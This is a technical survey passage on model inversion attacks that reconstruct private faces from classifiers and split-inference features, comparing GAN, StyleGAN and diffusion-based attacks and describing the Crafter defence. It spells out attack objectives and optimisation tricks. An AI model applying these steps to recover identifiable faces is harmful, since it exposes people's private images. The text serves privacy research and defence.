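# Defending against model inversion when the attacker's generator is unknown

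## Model inversion attacks and what the defender cannot see

A model inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct private data from a machine-learning model's parameters, outputs or intermediate values. Most research on images concerns faces, where a good reconstruction is enough to identify someone.

Most of the strong attacks rely on a second neural network, a generator, which turns a short vector of numbers (the latent code) into a realistic picture. The attacker searches the generator's pictures for one that fits the evidence. The attacker chooses and trains the generator in private, so the defender has to plan against a tool they cannot inspect. The defender can train a substitute generator and build the defence against that one, though this may or may not help if the attacker uses a different generator.

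### Two kinds of inversion

In class inversion, an attacker uses a trained classifier to try to produce a recognisable picture of one of its classes. Suppose a company trains a network to recognise its 1,000 employees, and an attacker gets hold of the network and a name from the staff list. The attacker looks for an image that the network assigns to that name with high confidence, hoping that it shows the employee's face. The image only has to be a recognisable likeness and need not match any photograph in the training set.

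Feature inversion tries to reconstruct one particular image from its features. The usual setting is split inference, in which a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network, called the encoder, and sends the resulting features to a server that runs the rest. For example, a make-up app might send features of a selfie to a server that recommends a lipstick, while the selfie itself stays on the phone. Someone who intercepts the features can try to rebuild the selfie, yet *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people think the image is safe because it never leaves the phone. Face-recognition systems have a similar weakness because they store a feature vector, called a template, for each person. In *LBFTI* (2026), the attacker obtains a template from a leaked database or an intercepted transmission, and one of the attacker's aims is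 to produce a face that passes the system's own identity check.

To prevent class inversion, the defender mostly has to change how the classifier learns. The defender has another option against feature inversion, which is to alter each set of features before it leaves the device.

Attackers also differ in their access to the target model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes with a small change to the input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) adds a label-only setting, in which the attacker sees the predicted class but no confidence score. White-box access is a realistic assumption in split inference. *Crafter* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defence for facial features, notes that the service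 gives its encoder to every user. An insider already has the encoder, and an outsider can get it by signing up as a customer.

### From pixels to generators

Inversion of face classifiers dates to 2015, when *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, recovered recognisable faces from a person's name and access to a recognition model. An earlier attack on a model for dosing the drug warfarin had inferred a patient's genetic marker by trying every possible value, which is infeasible for a photograph with some 10,000 pixels. The 2015 attack instead adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence. Online workers shown the results could pick the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time for the simplest of three models, and less often for the other two. Inversion did not succeed against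 deep networks until *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), using a variant called a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN).

Adjusting pixels fails on a deep network because gradient descent tends to find a meaningless pattern that the classifier accepts long before it finds a face. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and almost every way of setting them looks like static. The classifier learned only from faces, so nothing in its training stops it from giving high confidence to a pattern that is not a face. Zhang and colleagues ran the pixel attack against three deep classifiers that they had trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifiers assigned the resulting images to the intended people, but the images had no recognisable features, and a separate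 recognition network matched none of them to the right person.

A generator fixes this by restricting the search. The attacker first trains it on public images that show none of the people in the private data, so that it learns what faces look like in general. The attacker then freezes the generator and adjusts the latent code instead of the pixels, so that every candidate is at least roughly a face. With this change, the same separate network matched 28%, 44% and 46% of reconstructions from the three classifiers to the right person. Zhang and colleagues also tested faces they produced from public data alone, without using the classifier. None of these matched the right person, so the gain did not come merely from producing plausible faces.

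The basic objective for class inversion, roughly as Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, write it, is

z* = argmin over z of [ L_id(T(G(z)), c) + γ · L_prior(z) ]

Here z is the latent code, G(z) the picture the generator makes from it, T the target classifier and c the person the attacker wants. The identity loss L_id is small when T assigns the picture to c with high confidence. In *The Secret Revealer* it is the negative logarithm of the probability T gives to c. The second term penalises unrealistic pictures, and the constant γ sets its weight. The attacker starts from a random z, computes the gradient of the whole expression through T and G, moves z a little and repeats. Zhang and colleagues took 1,500 such steps from each of five random starts and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

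For feature inversion the attacker has intercepted features F and no class label, and the objective becomes

z* = argmin over z of ‖F − Enc(G(z))‖

where Enc is the encoder and the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean distance. The attacker looks for a picture that the encoder would have turned into the same features. This basic version has no separate realism term, so the generator alone keeps the result looking like a face.

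Both searches need gradients through the target, which a black-box attacker lacks. That attacker can instead send public images through the encoder, record the features, and train a decoder that maps features back to images. Reconstructing an image then takes one pass through the decoder. The decoder is usually trained to minimize squared error on pixels. Many images can share nearly the same features, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which Perera and colleagues explain is blurry wherever the images differ. Newer black-box attacks therefore also use generative models, which return one plausible image instead of a blend.

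### How a Wasserstein GAN works

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random latent codes into images. The discriminator D receives a mixture of real and generated images and outputs, for each, the probability that it is real. Formally the two play the game

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

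where E stands for an average, x runs over real images and z over random codes. Better discrimination raises the value and better forgeries lower it. An attacker needs only G once training ends, though D can serve as the realism term in the class-inversion objective.

GAN training is notoriously unstable. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) traced much of this instability to how training measures the gap between real and generated images. With a perfect discriminator, the generator effectively minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In their example, the real data are spread evenly along one vertical line in the plane and the generated data along a parallel line, a horizontal distance θ away. The divergence is log 2 whenever θ is not zero, and 0 when the lines coincide. Moving the generated line closer doesn't change the divergence until the lines meet, so gradient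 descent has no slope to follow. Real and generated images are often in much the same position, because each set fills only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values and the two slices barely meet.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) behaves better. Imagine one distribution as a pile of earth and the other as the shape the pile should take. The EMD is the least average distance over which someone would have to carry the earth:

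EMD(P, Q) = inf over γ in Π(P, Q) of E[‖x − y‖]

In this formula, γ is a transport plan, which pairs points x of P with points y of Q, and is unrelated to the weight γ above. Π(P, Q) is the set of all plans that move all of P's mass to form exactly Q. For the two lines, the EMD is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as they approach each other.

Nobody can search through all transport plans between two distributions of images. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same number in another form:

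EMD(P, Q) = sup over f of ( E[f(x)] for x from P − E[f(x)] for x from Q )

where f ranges over all 1-Lipschitz functions. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance its input moves. Without that limit one could multiply any useful f by a million and make the gap as large as one liked. With it, f can only build up a large gap between P and Q if the two really are far apart.

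A WGAN uses a neural network, the critic, in place of f. The critic gives each image a score instead of a probability. Each round of training updates the critic several times (five by default) to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, then updates the generator once to narrow it. If the critic is good, the gap approximates the EMD, up to a constant factor, and its gradient can be used to reduce the distance.

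The awkward part is keeping the critic 1-Lipschitz. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to a small range, typically between −0.01 and 0.01, and were frank that this was a terrible way to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushes the critic towards overly simple functions. They replaced it with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

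λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here D is the critic, λ is 10 in all the paper's experiments, and x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty grows as the critic's slope at x̂ moves away from 1. The target is 1 because the ideal critic has a slope of 1 almost everywhere along the lines joining real images to the generated images that the optimal transport plan pairs with them.

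A defender who learns that the attacker trained "a WGAN" still does not know the generator's architecture, because "WGAN" is the name of a training method that people can apply to very different networks. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of depth, width and other design choices and trained each one on small images, once as a WGAN with a gradient penalty and once with the ordinary GAN objective. With the gradient penalty, 198 of them reached a modest threshold on a standard score of image quality, compared with 111 with the ordinary objective.

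Two other kinds of generator, StyleGAN and diffusion models, matter for the attacks. StyleGAN is a GAN whose generator passes the latent code through a small extra network and feeds the result into every layer, so some layers control coarse traits such as pose and others control fine detail. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, so generating a picture takes many passes through the network instead of one.

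### How researchers measure success

Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that an independent recognition model assigns to the right person. The recognition model has to differ from the target model because an attack can produce an image that fools the target without showing a recognizable person. The recognition model in *The Secret Revealer* correctly identified the same people from real photographs 96% of the time.

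The evaluation model is less independent of the target than it may seem. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) collected reconstructions that did not look like the intended person and checked how often the evaluation model accepted them anyway. For an attack on a classifier of FaceScrub, another set of celebrity faces, one evaluation model accepted 89% of these failures and a second accepted 74%. For a different attack on CelebA, the rate was 98%. As a control, the study paired ordinary photographs of strangers with random names from the data, and the same models accepted fewer than 1% of them. The paper attributes the high acceptance rates to researchers usually training the evaluation model on the same private data and for the same task as the target, so a pattern that fools one often fools the other. It therefore seems wise to use attack accuracy to compare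 defences or attackers under the same test, not to count the people exposed.

Feature similarity gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no result. The researcher passes the reconstruction and the original through a recognition network and measures the distance or angle between the two feature vectors. Face-verification systems make the same comparison and accept a match when the similarity is above some threshold. Class inversion has no single original, so Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from the reconstruction's features to the centre of the target person's features.

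The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures pixel-level resemblance. It compares two images window by window on brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, then averages the results. Identical images score 1. A reconstruction with a low SSIM can still reveal who the person is. Wang and colleagues note that two photographs of one person, taken under different light and from different angles, have a low SSIM even though a recognition model still matches them. A reconstruction can also look like the original to a human observer but evade recognition models.

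Other pixel-level measures share the problem. In a comparison by Perera and colleagues, two inversion methods had almost the same peak signal-to-noise ratio (21.79 and 21.86 decibels), which is based on squared pixel error. But they scored 0.431 and 0.201 on a learned measure of perceptual difference, where lower is better. A defence that looks strong on one of these measures should also be checked on the others.

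### What the defender does not know

The defender has the target model, the private images and any features that leave the device. The attacker's side of the two objectives is another matter, and it hides several separate things:

- The architecture of the generator, which may be a plain convolutional network, a StyleGAN or a diffusion model. There may even be no generator of this sort at all. One attacker that Wang and colleagues consider trains a decoder and then adjusts the pixels of its output directly.
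- The latent dimension, or how many numbers z contains. Two generators of the same general design can differ here, and then the attacker is searching a different space.
- The training data, including how the attacker prepared it. When Zhang and colleagues trained their generator on a different collection of faces from the one behind the target, attack accuracy fell by 21 to 30 percentage points. Aligning and cropping the faces won back roughly half of the loss or more. Cutting the number of people in the public data to a tenth cost at most 7 points, so the source of the images mattered more than the quantity.
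- The weights. Two training runs with the same architecture and the same data end in different weights if they start from different random numbers, and the same z then gives a different face. Some attackers go on changing the weights during the attack. Zhang, Lan and colleagues describe one, PPDG, that fine-tunes a ready-made StyleGAN on "pseudo-private" data, images that stand in for the private ones.
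- The loss. For class inversion it may be the negative logarithm above or one of several replacements, with more or less weight on realism. For feature inversion, Euclidean distance between features is the common choice, though nothing obliges an attacker to use it.
- The optimiser, meaning the rule for updating z, the step size, the number of steps and the choice of starting points. An attack called PPA samples random codes, starts only from those that already score well, and filters the results again at the end.

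"Architecture unknown" describes only the first of these. A defender could guess the architecture correctly and still be wrong about the rest, or could face an unfamiliar architecture trained on the same public faces the defender used. Published threat models differ in what they assume the defender knows. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assume that the defender knows the attacker's loss but nothing about the generator. Experiments also change several unknowns at once. Replacing a WGAN with a ready-made StyleGAN changes the architecture and the weights, and often the latent dimension and the training data too. If a defence then fails, the defender cannot tell from the result alone which wrong guess was responsible.

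## How the generator shapes what an attack can recover

The generator limits which images an attack can reach and how the search can move between them. Most improvements on the first GAN-based attack, which *The Secret Revealer* introduced and later papers call GMI, loosen one or both limits. Many also change the loss or the optimiser, so their gains in attack accuracy don't come from the generator alone.

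### The images within reach

An attacker who freezes the generator G can recover only images of the form G(z), where z is the latent code. If the latent code holds 100 numbers and the images have 64 by 64 colour pixels, those images form a surface, or manifold, of at most 100 dimensions inside a 12,288-dimensional space. If the private face lies off the manifold, the attacker gets at best a nearby face, however long the search runs. A face on the manifold can also be hard to find, because the generator may produce it only from a tiny region of latent codes.

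The generator's training images largely determine where the manifold lies. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, notes that a learned generator is useful only to the extent that its images match the private ones. *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing between 20% and 80% of the generator's public training images with private ones from CelebA, which gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The attack did better as the mixture came closer to the private data, and this held for two public collections and three target networks.

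### The gradient that gets through

The second limit follows from the chain rule. Let J be the Jacobian of the generator, a matrix with one column for each number in the latent code. Each column records how the picture changes when the attacker nudges that number. If ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to the latent code is

∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL

so each entry measures how far the pixel gradient agrees with one column of J. The attacker then takes a step of size η in the latent code, and the picture changes by approximately

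−η J Jᵀ ∇ₓL

This is a combination of the columns of J, which all point along the manifold. The part of the pixel gradient that points away from the manifold has no effect on the picture.

Suppose a generator turns one latent number into a two-pixel picture, G(z) = (z, z), so both pixels always have the same brightness. If the target's pixel gradient is (3, −1), the latent gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, and a step of size η changes both pixels by −2η. Following the pixel gradient directly would darken the first pixel and brighten the second, but the generator can't produce that change. With a pixel gradient of (1, −1), the latent gradient would be zero and the search would stop, even though an attacker adjusting pixels directly could still lower the loss.

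*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* describes the generator's effect as a kind of noise removal. The pixel gradients of ordinary classifiers look like static when displayed as images. The generator removes most of this noise and keeps the part of the gradient that changes one plausible face into another.

The filter also stretches the component it keeps. In the example, the component of (3, −1) along the manifold is (1, 1), but J Jᵀ turns it into (2, 2). In general, the image moves further in directions to which the generator responds strongly. Two generators could therefore both be able to produce a given face, while the search reaches it with only one of them. A defender whose substitute generator can produce the right faces may still be wrong about how the attacker's search reaches them.

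### Does better alignment make a model easier to invert?

The same 2025 paper measures how much of the target's gradient survives the filter. It uses a singular value decomposition of J to build a matrix P that projects any vector onto the manifold's directions without stretching it. The alignment score is

‖P ∇ₓL‖ / ‖∇ₓL‖

A score of 1 means that the gradient lies entirely along the manifold, and 0 means that none of it does. Even a random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of latent dimensions and d is the number of pixel values. That is 0.090 for a small GAN with 100 latent dimensions at 64 by 64 pixels, and 0.058 for a StyleGAN with 512 latent dimensions at 224 by 224.

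Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly above these baselines. The scores stayed low throughout the attack while the classifier's confidence in the chosen person rose. At a score of 0.1, the useful part accounts for 1% of the gradient's squared length.

The authors then proposed that a model is easier to invert when its gradients align better with the generator's manifold. To test this, they fine-tuned face classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded alignment. They couldn't compute alignment with an attacker's generator during training, so they used the variational autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion instead. This network compresses an image into a short code and decodes it, and its decoder defines its own manifold. Storing the manifold's directions for some 2,700 training images took 30 gigabytes, so they restricted the test to 100 people.

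| Classifier | Alignment in training | Accuracy on real photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Attack accuracy rose slightly and then fell. The authors attribute the fall to Model C learning less about the faces, which leaves less to extract. This is plausible, because Models A and B leaked more than the ordinary classifier despite being less accurate. But the rise is under 3 percentage points and comes from a single attack on each model. A classifier with a different architecture showed the same rise and fall.

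The paper also makes a mathematical mistake. To save computation, the training term uses the alignment of the summed gradients for all the classes, which the paper presents as a bound on the average alignment of the separate gradients. The bound fails for the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which each lie at 45 degrees to the horizontal axis although their sum lies exactly along it. The experiment can still be valid, since the authors also measured alignment during an attack and found it clearly higher for Model B.

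Model B was trained to align with the autoencoder's manifold, and its gradients then aligned better with the manifold of a StyleGAN that had played no part in the training. So at least one property that a trainer shapes with a substitute generator can carry over to another generator. That property made the model more exposed to attack, however, so the result doesn't show that protection would carry over equally well.

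The paper also gives attackers a way to improve alignment without training anything. At each step, the attacker makes 50 variants of the current picture, computes the pixel gradient for each and averages the gradients. Static tends to cancel in the average, while directions the variants share remain. One version of the method makes the variants by adding random noise to the picture, and the other by cropping, flipping and slightly rotating it.

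Both versions were added to PPA, the 2022 attack that uses a ready-made StyleGAN, and tested on three classifier architectures and two sets of celebrity faces. Noise raised attack accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 points, while crops and rotations raised it by 5.2 to 12.7. The largest gain was on a FaceScrub classifier, where accuracy rose from 71.4% to 84.1%. The attacks took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. Fewer variants would probably be enough, since 20 gave nearly the same accuracy as 150 in a separate test.

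The results at 64 by 64 pixels were less consistent. Noise raised one attack from 60.5% to 76.8% but made several others slightly worse, and running times grew by a factor of 5 to 18. The authors suspect that noise does harm when the reconstructions are already poor. Averaging over crops could also work for a different reason, by discouraging patterns that fool the target only in one exact position. Alignment rose with both methods, but the tests don't separate the two explanations.

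### Training the generator with the target's help

GMI trains its generator only on public faces, without using the target model. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), by Chen, Kahla and colleagues, introduced KEDMI, which uses the target during training. KEDMI first runs every public image through the target and records the probability it assigns to each private person. The GAN's discriminator then learns to predict these probabilities as well as to distinguish real images from generated ones. This pushes the generator to keep the features that the target uses to tell the private people apart. Another training term favors generated images that the target classifies confidently, because it usually classifies its private training images confidently too.

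KEDMI also changes the search so that the attacker optimises the mean and variance of a normal distribution of latent codes, rather than a single code, and can draw many pictures of the same person from it. Chen and colleagues reported that the two changes together raised the success rate by 150%. In *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) reran both attacks on three CelebA classifiers. GMI reached 23%, 36% and 31%, and KEDMI reached 63%, 69% and 75%.

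For each private person, PLG-MI, a 2023 attack, selects the public images that the target scores highest for that person. It uses these images to train a conditional GAN, which takes a label as well as a latent code, so the attacker can search a separate region of images for each person. In the same rerun, PLG-MI reached between 97% and 99.7%, but it also uses a different loss from KEDMI, so the gain can't be attributed to the labels alone.

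These generators don't always work as well in new settings. In *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024) added layers to the three generators to produce 256-by-256-pixel images. They trained the generators on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, and attacked a FaceScrub classifier. KEDMI scored 12.7%, no better than GMI's 13.1%, while PLG-MI reached 75.8%.

### StyleGAN

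In an ordinary GAN, a small step in the latent code z may change the nose, hair and pose together. Faces that share a feature are scattered across many small regions of the latent space, and a search easily gets stuck in one of them. StyleGAN adds a network that converts z into a second code, w, in which these features are easier to change separately. An attacker can search over w instead of z.

In *MIRROR* (2022), An, Tao and colleagues based an attack on this idea. It keeps the code within the range that StyleGAN normally produces, and it randomly switches off parts of the target model during the search so that the picture doesn't depend on a few quirks of the network. For black-box targets, it searches with a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. On average, other recognition models assigned its pictures to the right person 15 times as often as those from earlier attacks. When participants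 saw a reconstruction mixed with pictures of people who closely resembled the target person, 89% picked it out correctly.

An and colleagues also tried a GAN that generates 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images but lacks StyleGAN's separation of features. The faces still looked unnatural and unlike the people they were meant to show. This suggests that higher resolution alone is not enough, although the comparison relies on looking at example images.

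PPA appeared the same year and reduced the computation needed for StyleGAN attacks, because attackers can reuse one ready-made generator against many targets. In the FaceScrub test by Qiu and colleagues, PPA reached 96.2% and GMI 13.1%, with both generators trained on FFHQ. StyleGAN may not explain the whole difference of 83 points, because PPA also applies random transformations to the pictures and, according to *Confidently Wrong*, uses a different loss. Qiu and colleagues also tested GMI with LOMMA, an add-on that improves the loss and uses extra classifiers trained to imitate the target. This combination reached 82.8% with GMI's own kind of GAN, so better optimisation could close more than four-fifths of the gap without StyleGAN.

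### Searching inside the generator

Qiu and colleagues' attack, IF-GMI, uses the same StyleGAN as PPA and starts by optimising w in the usual way. It then splits the generator into blocks and optimises the values that pass from one block to the next, working from the early blocks towards the output. These values can take combinations that no w would produce, so the attack can reach images off the original manifold. A limit on how far the values may move keeps the image coherent. Optimising through too many blocks lets the attack overfit to the target, and in one test accuracy peaked after three blocks.

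IF-GMI's extra reach matters most when the public images are a poor match for the private ones. Qiu and colleagues repeated the FaceScrub test with a StyleGAN trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. PPA's score fell from 96.2% to 62.8%, while IF-GMI's fell from 97.9% to 94.9%. Against a CelebA classifier, with the same generator, PPA scored 39.6% and IF-GMI scored 78.4%.

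In an ablation with FFHQ, removing only the search inside the generator lowered attack accuracy from 94.7% to 80.3%. This also reduced the number of optimisation steps, which could explain part of the drop. Both versions used the same generator, so a defender with an exact copy of it could still underestimate the attack by assuming that it searches only over latent codes.

### Retraining it on its own reconstructions

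An attacker can also reach new images by fine-tuning the generator, which shifts the manifold of images it produces. In PPDG, a method by Peng and colleagues, the attacker first runs an ordinary attack on one person and keeps the reconstructions that the target model still assigns to that person with high confidence after random transformations. The attacker then fine-tunes the generator on these, so that similar faces become more common among its outputs, and attacks again. The first reconstructions are imperfect, but they contain information about the private face that the public images lacked.

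The fine-tuning has to be gentle, because trying to match a StyleGAN's whole output to the reconstructions damaged its ability to generate faces. The method that worked first finds images that the generator already produces easily and that resemble the reconstructions, then adjusts the weights to bring those images closer to the reconstructions. A simpler version for small GANs continues the original training with the reconstructions added to the public images.

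In six tests with PPA, the best fine-tuning variant raised attack accuracy by 4 to 8.5 points, for example from 80.8% to 88.5% on one CelebA classifier. The attacks with and without fine-tuning took the same number of optimisation steps against the target, so the gain wasn't due to a longer search. Further rounds of fine-tuning raised accuracy again. At 64 by 64 pixels, an improved version of GMI gained about 12 points, but KEDMI with FFHQ as its public data gained only 0.3 points.

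The attack fine-tunes the generator separately for each person, so targeting 100 people produces 100 different generators. None of them exists before the attack starts, so a defender can't obtain them in advance, even by downloading the same StyleGAN.

### Diffusion models

Li and colleagues introduced Diff-MI in 2024 and described it as the first white-box model inversion attack based on a diffusion model. Like PLG-MI, it uses the target to label public images and trains a conditional generator on them. The attacker then connects the generator to the target and fine-tunes a few of the generator's layers, so that the target assigns each generated image a high score for the person it is meant to show.

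The final search works quite differently from a GAN attack. The attacker starts from random pixels x and adjusts them directly to reduce

E[‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²] + L_cls(T(x), c)

Here xₜ is the picture x after the attacker adds random noise ε, t sets the amount of noise, and ε_θ is the diffusion model's prediction of the noise for person c. The prediction is accurate if x resembles the faces the model was trained on, so the first term penalises implausible pictures. The second term is a classification loss. The target's gradient reaches the pixels without passing through a generator's Jacobian. The diffusion model favours plausible faces but doesn't confine the picture to a manifold, so the argument about tangent directions doesn't apply in the same form.

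Diff-MI had lower attack accuracy than PLG-MI on the three CelebA classifiers, with 93.5%, 97.4% and 94.9% against 97.5%, 99.7% and 99.7%. But when online workers saw a reconstruction from each attack beside real photographs of the person, they chose Diff-MI's as the better likeness 73% of the time. Diff-MI also did better on chest X-rays, with 63.5% against 52.9% for KEDMI and 37.4% for PLG-MI.

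In one ablation, removing the fine-tuning step lowered Diff-MI's attack accuracy from 93.5% to 75.9%, but workers rated the resulting pictures as more realistic and slightly closer to the real person. Li and colleagues caution that realism probably influences judgements of likeness.

*DiffMI* (2025), a different attack despite the name, avoids training a generator for each target. It instead adjusts the latent codes of an existing diffusion model that takes no label, and it works on face-recognition systems that compare feature vectors. In white-box and black-box tests, it outperformed earlier training-free attacks and came close to attacks that train for a specific target. It also broke systems designed to resist inversion. The paper suggests that a system that is good at matching identities may be inherently vulnerable.

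### How much of the gain is architecture?

Two studies changed the loss or the step size but kept the generator fixed. Peng and colleagues compared GMI and KEDMI with and without LOM, a loss that works on the classifier's raw scores instead of its probabilities. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) kept PPA's StyleGAN, replaced the loss with variants of cross-entropy and made the initial step size ten times larger. One variant gives small negative weights to people other than the one being reconstructed, which stops the gradient from fading as the classifier becomes confident. The table gives both studies' results for undefended classifiers, along with the effect of changing only the public images.

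| What changed | Attack and private data | Attack accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | GMI, CelebA | 17.6% → 64.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Loss | KEDMI, CelebA | 72.8% → 86.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Loss and step size | PPA, FaceScrub | 82.3% → 96.9% | Smith and colleagues |
| Loss and step size | PPA, CelebA | 45.9% → 69.5% | Smith and colleagues |
| Public images, from CelebA to FFHQ | GMI with LOM, CelebA | 64.5% → 38.2% | Peng and colleagues |
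| Public images, from CelebA to FFHQ | KEDMI with LOM, CelebA | 86.5% → 57.6% | Peng and colleagues |

These changes are as large as many of the gains papers report for new generators. An attack using an old GAN with a good loss can be much stronger than the GAN's original results suggest, particularly if the GAN's training images resemble the private ones.

Resolution also matters. In the tests by Li and colleagues, PPA, which uses StyleGAN, reached only 22.9% against a CelebA classifier at 64 by 64 pixels, about half of KEDMI's 44.6% with the same public data. Against a classifier of the same type at 224 by 224, PPA reached 77.3%. The two PPA tests also differ in face cropping and in the model used to judge the results, so resolution may not explain the whole difference. Still, the low-resolution result shows that using StyleGAN doesn't always make an attack more successful.

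The same attack can score differently from one paper to the next. With an FFHQ StyleGAN and the same type of FaceScrub classifier, PPA reached 96.2% in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, 83.2% in Peng and colleagues' and 81.5% in the manifold paper. The experiments behind the two lower figures left out PPA's last stage, which discards the weaker reconstructions. Comparing generators across papers can easily mix in differences like this one.

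None of these studies changes the generator's architecture while holding the public images, loss, optimiser and resolution fixed. The closest comparison is between two papers that both used GMI against the same type of CelebA classifier at 64 by 64 pixels, with FFHQ as the public data. Peng and colleagues got 38.2% with a small GAN and the LOM loss, while *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* got 73.1% with a StyleGAN. The second attack also used LOMMA's extra classifiers, so although StyleGAN probably helps, the published figures don't show how much.

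## Building a defence around a substitute generator

Crafter, the defence for facial features by Wang and colleagues, uses a generator available to the defender in place of the attacker's unknown one. A trusted party trains a WGAN on public faces and gives it to users. Before a user's device sends any features to the server, it simulates an attacker who inverts them with this WGAN. It then alters the features until the simulated attacker reconstructs a different face. In the paper's main tests, the real attacker uses the same WGAN, so the defender's substitute is an exact match.

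### What the device changes

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of service. In the first, a company has already trained the encoder and the server's model together, as in the make-up app, and the user wants a prediction. In the second, the company collects features from many volunteers and trains a new model on them, for example to detect facial expressions. In both cases, Crafter alters only the features that leave the device, so the encoder and the server's software stay the same.

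Pulling a user's features towards a stranger's face makes sense only if the server doesn't need to know who the user is. A make-up recommender, for example, can work from hair colour and face shape. But the face-recognition templates that *LBFTI* turns back into faces each have to match one person. If a device altered its owner's template this way, the system would lock the owner out.

Many earlier defences try to push the attacker's reconstruction away from the original photograph, whereas Crafter pulls it towards what Wang and colleagues call average faces. These are random outputs of the generator, and none of them shows a private user. The name is a little misleading because they are not blends of many people. In the conference slides, the raw features of "Alice" lead the attacker to Alice, and the altered ones lead to "Bob".

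A small change in the features could turn Alice into Bob partly because the feature space has far more dimensions than the generator can use. One of the encoders in the paper, the first layers of ResNet18, turns a 64-by-64 colour image into 16,384 numbers, which is more than the image itself contains. The WGAN for these images takes a latent code of 500 numbers, so the features of its faces fill at most a 500-dimensional surface. A real photograph's features usually lie off that surface, and the attacker looks for the nearest point on it. If the surface bends a lot, a small change in the photograph's features can make a very different face the nearest one.

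### The objective

Let X be the private image, Enc(X) its original features and F the altered features that the device will send. The device solves

min over F, max over D of [ L_p(D, z*(F)) + β · L_u(F) ]

with

z*(F) = argmin over z of ‖F − Enc(G(z))‖

L_p(D, z*(F)) = E[D(G(z_r))] − E[D(G(z*(F)))]

L_u(F) = ‖F − Enc(X)‖

The simulated attacker finds the code z*(F) for F, and G(z*(F)) is the face the attacker would see. The codes z_r are random, so G(z_r) represents the average faces.

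As in WGAN training, a critic D estimates the earth mover's distance, here between the reconstructions and the average faces. But the generator's weights stay frozen, and the device instead changes F to raise the reconstructions' scores.

The utility loss L_u, weighted by β, keeps F close to the original features. A large β preserves the server's accuracy but lets the attacker recover more of the user's face. L_u doesn't involve the server's model, so the device can protect features for a task that nobody has chosen yet. This assumes that a small change to the features, in any direction, does little harm to the task.

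No term in the objective measures whether the reconstruction looks like the user. Crafter relies on pulling the reconstruction towards other faces to remove the likeness.

The problem is nested, because the device can't evaluate L_p for a given F without first running the attack on it. Wang and colleagues solve it for a batch of images as follows:

1. Set F to Enc(X) for every image, and draw a random latent code for each one to produce the average faces.
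2. Run the simulated attack, searching for the codes z* whose faces best match the current F.
3. Update the critic several times on the reconstructions and the average faces, with the usual gradient penalty.
4. Compute how the critic's scores would change if each z* moved, and convert this into a gradient with respect to F.
5. Add β times the gradient of L_u, and change F by one step of Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each number separately.
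6. Return to step 2. The timing tests use 500 rounds.

### The gradient through the attack

Step 4 is the difficult one because F affects the privacy loss only through the attacker's answer z*, which comes from a long search rather than a formula. The device could record every step of the search and differentiate through all of them, but the memory needed grows with the number of steps.

The implicit function theorem offers a shortcut. At the end of a successful search, the slope of the attacker's loss L_inv with respect to z is zero:

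∇_z L_inv(F, z*(F)) = 0

If F changes slightly, z* has to move so that the slope stays zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to F gives

H · (dz*/dF) + M = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_inv with respect to z, and it measures how sharply the loss curves around z*. M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, and it records how the slope in z changes when F changes. Solving for the unknown term and applying the chain rule gives

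dz*/dF = −H⁻¹M

dL_p/dF = −(∂L_p/∂z*) · H⁻¹M

The device needs only the end point of the search for this, whatever path the search took.

A linear example is a good check, because there the answer is known in advance. Suppose that the generator and encoder together multiply the latent code by a matrix A, so that Enc(G(z)) = Az, and let the attacker minimise ½‖F − Az‖². The slope is AᵀAz − AᵀF. Setting it to zero gives the familiar least-squares solution

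z* = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀF

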